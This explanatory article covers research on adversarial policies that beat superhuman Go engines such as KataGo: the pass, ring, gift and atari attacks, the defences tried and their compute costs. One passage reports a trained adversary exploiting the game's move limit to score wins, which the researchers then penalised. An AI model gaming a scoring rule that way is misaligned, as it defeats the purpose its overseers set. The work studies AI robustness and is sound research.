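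With one visit, KataGo plays straight from its network without searching, at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, and that at 512 its Elo rating is over 600 points above the top human's. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available engine and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

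### A search that uses the victim's network

The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one privilege was that it could run KataGo's network on any position, though it could not read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can run the network this way.

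The adversary trained in the same general way as KataGo, but on games against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The search also had to change. At each of its own turns within the search, the adversary follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α P(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined after move c, and P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to c. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number examined after c, and the constant α sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for plausible moves that the search has barely examined, and shrinks as it examines them more.

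An ordinary search uses a mirror image of this formula for the opponent's turns, so its results come to reflect the opponent's best reply. The adversary's search instead samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. Suppose a trap has an easy escape that KataGo's network misses 95% of the time. An ordinary search would soon find the escape and abandon the trap, while the adversary's search would find that the trap works 95% of the time.

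Timbers and colleagues' attacker predicted replies using only the victim's network, without its search, to save computing power. Wang and colleagues mostly did the same, with 600 visits for the adversary, but they also built a version that needs much more computing power because it runs KataGo's full search each time it simulates a KataGo turn.

The adversary's network began with random weights, partly to steer it toward finding odd weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. It was also much smaller than KataGo's. As in the attack on AlphaZero, the victim got stronger in stages. The team began with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the latest network playing without search, the team turned search on and gradually raised the number of visits. The longest curriculum had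 28 stages and ended at 131,072 visits.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed instead, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The match used *Tromp–Taylor* rules, which let a computer score a game without players agreeing which stones are dead. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. The stray stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

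KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games and won the other three. After its last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

An attacker needed no training to beat some versions of KataGo's network. One version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win.

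Many Go players were unimpressed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, several argued that KataGo had really won these games. Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them before scoring. On this view, the adversary had exploited a technicality that KataGo's users would not want it to take into account.

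One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its network receives the current rules as an input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier against people. Some critics pointed out that its training rules exempt players from capturing stray stones inside completely secure territory. But KataGo's territory in these games was not secure enough for the exemption to apply, and a critic who had raised the point withdrew it. KataGo also stopped passing when given a little search, which is hard to explain if it was correctly playing by other rules.

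A better objection is that the attack hardly matters in practice. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% if it used a search that models KataGo exactly but takes more compute. With 16 visits, it won only 8% even with that search, and at 32 the attack no longer worked. People rarely run KataGo with so few visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), an early version of the paper, had reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with near-superhuman search. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu confirmed the flaw in the network but found that even a tiny amount of search removed it. The lower win rates given above come from a later evaluation with settings closer to those of normal matches.

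The team then patched KataGo and attacked it again. The patched engine cannot pass until its only legal moves are inside territory that the opponent could not take even with unlimited free turns. It was nearly as strong as the original, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

The patch often prevented the engine from passing in a *seki*, a standoff where passing is the right choice because whichever player moves first loses stones. One adversary, which had started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs, but it lost to unpatched KataGo. Another adversary, which had started from random weights, found a more serious weakness.

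### The cyclic attack, move by move

The new adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. *Game analysis*, on the project's website, describes a typical game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits.

1. **Moves 1 to 9.** The adversary opens with poor moves. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 90%, and a strong human would also much prefer KataGo's position.
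2. **Move 20.** The adversary starts to build a small, square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges, so KataGo comes to dominate the centre.
3. **Move 74.** The adversary begins to make use of the "dead" group. KataGo's stones surround it, and over the next hundred or so moves they link up into a ring. The adversary meanwhile builds a second wall around the outside of the ring.
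4. **Up to move 188.** KataGo can still save the ring with simple moves, and would then win by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might find them. KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. **Move 189.** The adversary cuts off the last escape. The ring can no longer avoid capture.
6. **Moves 190 to 298.** The game continues, but KataGo can't make up for the loss, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

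KataGo's large lead probably helps the adversary. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo is already so strong around the ring that it can ignore several moves there without lowering its estimate of its position. The attack also needs a large enough board, as the adversary set up rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

The adversary took a while to settle on this strategy. About 40% of the way through training, it was capturing large groups of various shapes, often by surrounding them with many small threats. This beat KataGo's network without search but almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Halfway through, the adversary was mostly attacking rings. It didn't consistently beat KataGo with search enabled until near the end of training, when it had learned to induce KataGo's fatal mistake several moves before the capture.

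### How much search helps

The table gives the final adversary's results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo's visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million, it examines about 17,000 times as many positions as the adversary and can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The 72% win rate is fairly rough because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable for a player this weak.

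More search seems to make KataGo harder to exploit, but part of the drop in the adversary's win rate may occur because the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches more. In some of the games it lost, the adversary had trapped a ring but delayed the capture because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended.

To separate the two effects, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. More search therefore improved KataGo's play in these positions, regardless of what the adversary predicted.

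But those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games from the earlier version. When the team gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

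Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and much more than the pass attack took. Most of it went to making KataGo search deeply in the later training games. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's own training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched engine with 4,096 visits.

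### Strong against KataGo, weak at Go

Wang and colleagues checked whether ordinary players could beat their adversaries, because an adversary that beat KataGo by being better at Go would reveal little about KataGo's flaws. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times, according to the project's page *Human games*.

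The team also ran the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. These tests were slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search predicted that humans would move like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

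The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had argued earlier that such cycles become less common in real games as players get stronger. KataGo's results against other strong players may fit that pattern, but a very weak player can evidently still complete a cycle.

### The attack on other engines

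The team also tested the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it was often wrong about these opponents' moves.

These win rates are low but still far too high for a novice. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post that explains the attack, the researchers calculate that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary won these games with the same ring attack, so occasional unrelated blunders can't explain the wins.

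The engines probably judge rings more similarly than the win rates suggest. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on particular positions and found that all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo. An experienced player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, thinks the hard part for the adversary is getting the ring onto the board. For most of the game, the engine is so far ahead that many moves are almost equally good, and engines differ in which they choose. The adversary seems to have memorised sequences that work on KataGo, and these fail when another engine replies with an unexpected move.

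### How a person learned it

People can adapt more easily, as the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, showed. He was one level below the top amateur rank, according to American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023). He studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help.

He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He lost the other game even though he captured the ring as planned, because the bot had enough points elsewhere. In separate games, he gave the same bot a head start of three, five and then nine stones and won every time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

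Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. The adversary had won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, though with a limit of 40,000 visits. The difference in search may explain part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that Pelrine had learned the idea behind the attack, not just a set of moves. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several more engines, including FineArt and Sai.

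*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the human version as a recipe. The player makes a small group inside the engine's territory, with barely enough room to survive, and lets the engine surround it. The player then loosely surrounds the engine's surrounding stones and starts to fill their liberties. By a normal count, the player would often lose this race, but the engine tends to play elsewhere instead of defending. According to the post, most people still couldn't do it, because it takes good basic Go skills and the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

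### Why the engines misjudge rings

In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. In others the estimate swung back and forth. *Game analysis* describes a game played with 4,096 visits in which the estimate was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again on move 266, rose to 99% on move 268 and fell for the last time on move 272, one move before KataGo lost the ring.

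Wu suggests that the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails when a group forms a ring. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. To judge a long group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone over many layers. A natural method is for each point to take the liberty count from one side, add any liberties of its own and pass the total on.

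Suppose 20 stones stand in a line and each has one liberty that it shares with no other stone. Counting from one end to the other gives the correct total of 20. If the same stones form a ring, the count has no end at which to stop, so it passes the first stone and adds the same liberties again, reaching 40 after two laps. The group then looks much safer than it is. To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

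The simpler method would almost always be good enough. Wu estimates that fewer than 1 in 1,000 games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. Self-play would also do little to expose the mistake, because the opponent is a copy that misjudges rings in the same way and has no particular reason to attack them.

Wu says he is more than 70% confident in the general idea. His best evidence is that KataGo judges a position correctly once he edits it to break the ring, even if the inner group is still surrounded. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had questioned the theory because KataGo can solve other problems involving surrounded groups. Wu replied that the theory predicts this, since those problems contain no large ring.

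Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the mistake inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The difference completed or broke a ring but had almost no effect on the score, the best move or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo judged the two positions very differently. The network's internal activity was fairly similar for both positions up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 *channels*, each a map of the whole board, differed at almost every point.

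The same channels stood out when the team compared KataGo with a later version trained on ring positions. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the changed stone made no difference to it. This is good evidence that the channels respond to rings, but it doesn't show that the error begins there. The two versions' activity had started to diverge before layer 26, most clearly from around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root cause. They did not test whether changing the channels' activity would make KataGo judge rings correctly.

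A later experiment casts doubt on the part of Wu's explanation that involves convolutional networks. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes an engine built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this engine at 512 visits, and with further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks are not the root cause. The other part of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play for an engine to learn to judge them properly, could still be right. Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do any better.

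People had found other blind spots in Go engines before rings. Many engines misread *ladders*, a chase across the board that beginners learn early, and certain complicated openings. Because players already knew about these weaknesses, Wu could fix them in KataGo by hand, with a special program for ladders and extra training positions for the openings. Nobody seems to have realised that rings could consistently beat a top engine until the adversary did it.

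### Are these engines superhuman?

The human victories started an argument about whether to still call these engines superhuman. Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, took Pelrine's 14–1 result as a sign that "superhuman" intelligence isn't always what people think, even in a single game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further, arguing that the best engines are not beyond human ability if a strong amateur can reliably beat them.

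One commenter called this misleading because a program, not Pelrine, discovered the strategy, using a sizeable fraction of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The writer replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that someone who beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with an opening found by a computer would still have beaten him. The commenter answered that querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness would be a borderline case.

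The comparison with Carlsen slightly understates KataGo's weakness. As the writer points out, a computer could probably find mistakes in Carlsen's play, but only a player of nearly his strength could exploit them. Pelrine beat KataGo with a plan he could explain in a few sentences, and the program that found it plays like a novice.

Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, meaning that its estimated Elo rating is higher than any human's. They estimate this rating from a chain of matches between engines. They acknowledge that this method assumes a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weaker ones, which is not true of their own adversary.

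Both sides largely agree about the facts. They mostly dispute whether "superhuman" should describe an engine's usual results or its results against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses. By the first standard, KataGo was superhuman both before and after the attack. The second standard is harder to apply because it depends on what people know. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either flaw before their work. The ring weakness already existed, but people learned how to exploit it from a program.

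## Can a Go engine be trained out of its weaknesses?

Training can make a Go engine resist a known attack, but new attacks have been much harder to prevent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: adding ring positions to the training games, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network. New adversaries trained against the defended engines found serious weaknesses in all of them, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack that Wang and colleagues had found.

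There were good reasons to expect training to work better than it did. Go engines play far better than people, and an adversary can only make legal moves. An engine shouldn't have to become weaker to become harder to exploit, because perfect play can't be exploited. The ring attack also has a simple defense that is easy to teach to novices. The defender captures the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

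### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first fix in December 2022. He wrote a set of positions based on the adversary's games, and KataGo began 0.08% of its self-play games from them. KataGo still played both sides, but the network learned from these games how ring fights end. The set grew as players online found other rings that the engine misjudged, and the share of games that began from these positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

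This worked well against the original adversary, which had won every game against the 2022 network playing without search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the attackers' website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo was winning 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, still without search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a very high rate for a program that plays at about a novice's level against people.

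### The gift attack

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues took an early copy of the original adversary, from before it learned to use rings, and trained it further against KataGo's strongest network. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games with KataGo playing at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

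The adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones. An opponent can never capture a group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*. The adversary builds a group with only one eye, which KataGo should be able to capture. KataGo then adds a stone to one of its own nearby, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. Normally KataGo could take that stone back, but this would recreate the position from before it added its stone, and the *superko* rule forbids repeating a position. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye and save its group.

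*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, describes one of these games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered its opponent two stones on move 206, when this was harmless, and kept making similar offers. On move 344, the gift saved a large opposing group that should have died. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

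This is a strange mistake, because KataGo had trained under the superko rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. After the team told him about the attack, Wu checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was probably not a side effect of training on rings.

The gift attack works much less well when KataGo searches more. Pelrine used it to beat the network playing without search, but several attempts by people to beat KataGo at 256 and 512 visits failed.

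During training, this adversary also learned to exploit the rules for ending a game. It prolonged many games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. A position can look won at that point and still be lost if play continues. When the researchers began counting games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they penalized these games more than ordinary losses.

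### Larger rings

KataGo was also still vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against newer ones. The retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that KataGo's extra training had left fewer kinds of ring that worked.

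In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary won only 3% at 4,096. The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. The resulting adversary, which builds larger, more elongated rings, won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training while it was still improving because games against an engine that searches deeply take a lot of compute.

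KataGo's extra training seems to have made ring attacks harder for people to carry out. In 2023, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot. Against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to win with the first of the new ring attacks. But with the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because ring fights vary in too many ways to cover by adding examples. The groups can have different numbers of liberties and eyes of different sizes, they can share liberties, and three or four groups can be involved at once. A person can often understand the idea from a few examples, but a network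 seems to need examples of most of the combinations.

Wu describes another rule of thumb that fails on rings. An eye is usually *false*, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that both look false by this test. Human players find this confusing at first too, but they usually understand it once somebody explains it.

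### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had been adding positions after other people found the attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else could use them. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo, from before the ring training, and the original adversary. They then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the engine until its results against the latest adversary stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.
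2. Freeze the engine and train the adversary further against it. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it reaches a limit on computing power.

This resembles league training with a single exploiter, except that the engine and the exploiter take turns learning. It gave the engine far more practice against attacks than KataGo's official training did, and the adversary could invent new positions without help from a Go expert.

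In every round, the engine quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from all previous rounds. But it rarely won 100% of games, even against opponents that played very badly by normal standards.

The adversaries kept finding new rings, varying their size and position and the shape of the group inside. A person can defend against all of these in much the same way, but the engine had to learn to handle them more or less separately. The later adversaries could usually beat the earlier engines as well, so each defence had apparently fixed one version of a weakness while leaving others that had been there from the start.

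The final adversary used only 600 visits, but it won 59% of its games against the final engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, about a hundred times as many visits as its own. The final engine still did somewhat better than the 2022 engine, which had lost 72% of its games to the original adversary even with 10 million visits.

The final adversary had developed alongside the engine, so Tseng and colleagues also tested the engine against an adversary that had not. They trained the early copy of the original adversary against the finished engine, without access to the versions in between. It learned a new ring attack that leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. The engine eventually makes the fatal mistake of filling its own group's last liberty, when almost any other move would be better.

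This atari attack won 81% of games at 512 visits and took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the engine. It won 13% even when the adversary did no search. But it won only 4% against the engine at 4,096 visits, and further training did not seem to help. Another new adversary won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when the engine searched more. The original adversary, by contrast, had improved rapidly at high visits once it could beat KataGo at low ones, so the nine rounds did make the engine harder to attack when it searched more.

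They probably also made the engine weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 KataGo, where training started, beat the final engine in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 points on the chess Elo scale. Some of the loss may have come from the team switching off several of KataGo's usual training features to keep the experiment simple.

Tseng and colleagues call an engine *human-robust* if it doesn't lose games that a person of ordinary skill could have saved by taking over at the right moments. None of the defended engines met this standard, because an amateur could avoid the fatal mistakes almost every time. The engines also needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves that searched a fixed amount.

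### Changing the neural network

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks cause the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer* trained from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals (see *Vision transformer*). Its loss followed a complicated opening that other engines had also misplayed, and it won the rematch after its opponent agreed to avoid that opening.

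The transformer lost 78% of its games to the retrained ring adversary, which ruled out convolutional networks as the root cause. Pelrine also beat it with a ring attack when it was playing at 65,536 visits. The type of network could still affect the severity of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Their transformer had also received less than 3% as much training compute as the 2022 KataGo network.

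Combining the two types of network has had some success. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. A ResTNet and a purely convolutional network of the same depth both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, taken from the adversary's games against KataGo. They played 30 games from each position.

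| Network | Games lost to the ring attack | Error in judging the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 70% | 2.58 |
| ResTNet | 24% | 1.07 |

The last column shows how well each network predicted which player would end up owning the ring's stones. Predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the error is the average squared difference from the right answer, so a network that always predicted the wrong extreme would have an error of 4. If every prediction were exactly −1 or 1, these errors would mean that the convolutional network misjudged about 65% of the rings and ResTNet about 27%, which is close to how often they lost.

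ResTNet was better at resisting rings and also somewhat stronger at ordinary Go. With five seconds per move, it won 61% of its games against a set of small KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional network.

However, Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet with an adversary that had learned to beat KataGo, and did not train a new one against ResTNet. The vision transformer shows that such a test can mislead. Before its further training, the same adversary had won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer. ResTNet's 24% isn't directly comparable, because those games started with the ring already on the board, but it is still weak evidence of how ResTNet would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

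The experiment also suggests that engines can learn to misjudge rings without self-play, which Tseng and colleagues considered a likely cause. Ju and colleagues had trained both networks only on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still lost 70% of its games to the ring attack. If large rings are rare in human games too, the main problem may be a lack of examples, and self-play only one cause of that lack.

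### What attack and defence cost

Defending against a known attack takes little computing power. In the first of the nine rounds, the engine's results against the original adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days (14 days of work for one graphics processor). Training that adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days. Over all nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power on attack as on defence, or about 5,100 GPU-days compared with 280, judging by their figures.

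The engine could only learn to resist an attack once somebody had found it, so the defender had to supply the compute for both sides of every round. If each attack takes 18 units of compute and each defence takes 1, nine rounds take the defender 171 units. An attacker who then finds one more weakness uses about 18. The attacker can also wait until the engine is finished and frozen, while the defender cannot know how many weaknesses are left.

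The table shows how much training each new attack needed beyond that of the earlier adversary it started from.

| Attack | Engine | Extra training (GPU-days) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,700 | 91% at 512 visits |
| Repeated ring shape | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,100 | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Larger ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 290 | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Atari | Engine after nine rounds | 1,240 | 81% at 512 visits |
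| Retrained ring adversary | Vision transformer | 410 | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attacks took much more compute than a defence would, but much less than building a strong engine. Training the May 2024 KataGo network took about 41,500 GPU-days, and the extra training for the larger ring attack came to less than 1% of that. An attacker without an earlier adversary to start from would need more. Counting all the earlier training that the attack built on, its total compute rises to 9% of KataGo's.

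The defences did make some attacks harder to train. The atari attack took about twice as much extra training as the average attack in the nine rounds, although it started from a much less developed adversary, and it still failed when the engine searched more. If each new attack were harder to find than the last, a defender might eventually make attacks too difficult for most people without removing every weakness.

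Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect an engine completely. Because finding attacks was the bottleneck, they suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate them, such as *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the network's internal activity during training instead of searching for whole games that it loses. Success would depend largely on how well a network generalises from the attacks it has seen. After nine rounds, the network showed little sign of having learned the general idea of a ring, which fits Wu's view that there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

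Another suggestion is to let the engine keep learning while people are attacking it. An adversary would no longer have a fixed target, and an exploit might stop working soon after its first success. This is fairly attractive because known attacks are easy to defend against, but the engine would still lose the games in which an attack was new.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. According to its training site, version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official version to support transformer networks, which the site describes as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The project uploaded the first transformers to its main training run in late August, after releasing version 1.18, and began using them for self-play. By mid-September it had stopped accepting training games from older versions. Its strongest reliably rated network is now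 a transformer.

There appears to be no published test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues did not attack KataGo's largest network, because their software would have needed extra work to run it. The latest networks may well resist rings better than the vision transformer did, since they are much stronger and the project had spent years adding ring positions to its training games. But the earlier results give little reason to assume that a new adversary would fail.

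The networks' ratings can't settle the question, because KataGo calculates them only from games between its own networks. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated for this reason.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Tseng and colleagues also suggest training methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, which in Go would leave no weakness for an adversary to exploit. One is the method used to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. It penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference policy, then updates the reference and repeats, which helps stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Another is PSRO, which repeatedly trains a new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues hope that such methods could discover strategies like the ring attack during training and teach the engine to counter them.

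DeepNash showed that this kind of training can work in Stratego, whose game tree Tseng and colleagues describe as 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. But the size of the game tree doesn't determine how hard it is to remove every weakness, and a program can be close enough to an equilibrium to play very well while still misjudging rare positions. A penalty that prevents cycling between strategies also may not help much if neither side ever tries to attack a ring of stones.

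Results from other games are mixed. Dewey and colleagues' Liar's Poker agent became harder to exploit as it trained with an equilibrium-seeking algorithm, but PSRO did little to protect Li and colleagues' Street Fighter II agents from new exploiters. Neither DeepNash's method nor PSRO seems to have produced a superhuman Go engine that researchers could test in the same way.

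## When does selection for winning favour agents that only exploit others?

If enough opponents share a flaw, selection for winning favours an agent that does nothing but exploit it. One adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, but played like a novice against people. It would finish first in a tournament against copies of KataGo and close to last in one against amateurs.

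### A population of engines, exploiters and amateurs

A simple model shows how common the flawed opponents have to be. Suppose a large population contains copies of one Go engine, copies of an exploiter, and players of amateur strength. They meet at random, and each type multiplies according to its win rate. The table gives the chance that the player in each row beats the player in each column.

| | Engine | Exploiter | Amateur |
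|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 50% | 3% | 100% |
| Exploiter | 97% | 50% | 0% |
| Amateur | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Every game has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate across the population is always 50%. A type becomes more common if its win rate is above 50% and rarer if it is below.

Start with exploiters so rare that they almost never meet one another. If engines make up a share x of the population, amateurs make up 1 − x. The exploiter wins 97% of its games against engines and none against amateurs, so its win rate is 0.97x. It spreads if

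0.97x > 0.5, or x > 0.515,

which means that engines must make up about 52% of its opponents. An engine wins half its games against other engines and all its games against amateurs, so its win rate is 0.5x + 1 − x. The exploiter outscores the engine if

0.97x > 0.5x + 1 − x, or x > 0.680.

When engines make up between 52% and 68% of the population, engines and exploiters both spread at the expense of amateurs, but engines spread faster. This growth then pushes the engines' share past 68%. An exploiter that survives the early period, when amateurs are common, can therefore outgrow the engines later.

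The three types are in balance when each has a win rate of exactly 50%. Let e, p and a be the shares of engines, exploiters and amateurs. Subtracting 0.5 from every win rate in the table gives three conditions:

- for engines, 0.5a − 0.47p = 0
- for exploiters, 0.47e − 0.5a = 0
- for amateurs, 0.5p − 0.5e = 0

The last condition gives e = p, and the first gives a = 0.94p. The shares add up to 1, so 2.94p = 1. The balanced population therefore has about 34% engines, 34% exploiters and 32% amateurs. This mixture is also the Nash equilibrium of the table.

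A population does not necessarily settle at the balance point. Suppose it starts with 90% engines, 1% exploiters and 9% amateurs, and in each generation every type's share is multiplied by twice its win rate. After three generations, exploiters have grown to about 6% and amateurs have fallen to 0.003%. A population of a few thousand would probably have no amateurs left by then. Nothing would then stop the exploiters from replacing the engines, and the final population would lose to almost any amateur. If selection is very gradual instead, the shares circle the balance point, and amateurs never fall below about 0.3%.

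### Which numbers are real

The exploiter's 97% win rate comes from 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its 0% against amateurs is too low. Wang and colleagues say their adversary loses to most amateurs, and its novice-level rank on a public server suggests it beat some beginners. If it won 10% of its games against amateurs, it would start to spread when engines made up 46% of opponents instead of 52%. The assumption that amateurs always lose to the engine is nearly true, except for those who have learned the ring attack. The 50% win rate between players of the same type follows from symmetry, provided they alternate colours.

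The rest of the model is assumed. No Go server lets players multiply according to their win rates, and real players choose their opponents and learn from defeats. The model also treats all engines as copies of one program. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, so if Leela Zero replaced half of those copies, the adversary's average win rate against engines would be about 52%. It could then spread only if engines made up 97% of its opponents. A mix of engines could therefore protect a population even if each engine had an exploitable flaw.

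The table repeats the calculation for two lower win rates to show the effect of making the engine harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits, and the larger-ring adversary won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

| Exploiter's win rate against engines | Engines needed for it to spread | Engines needed for it to outscore them | Balanced mix (engines / exploiters / amateurs) |
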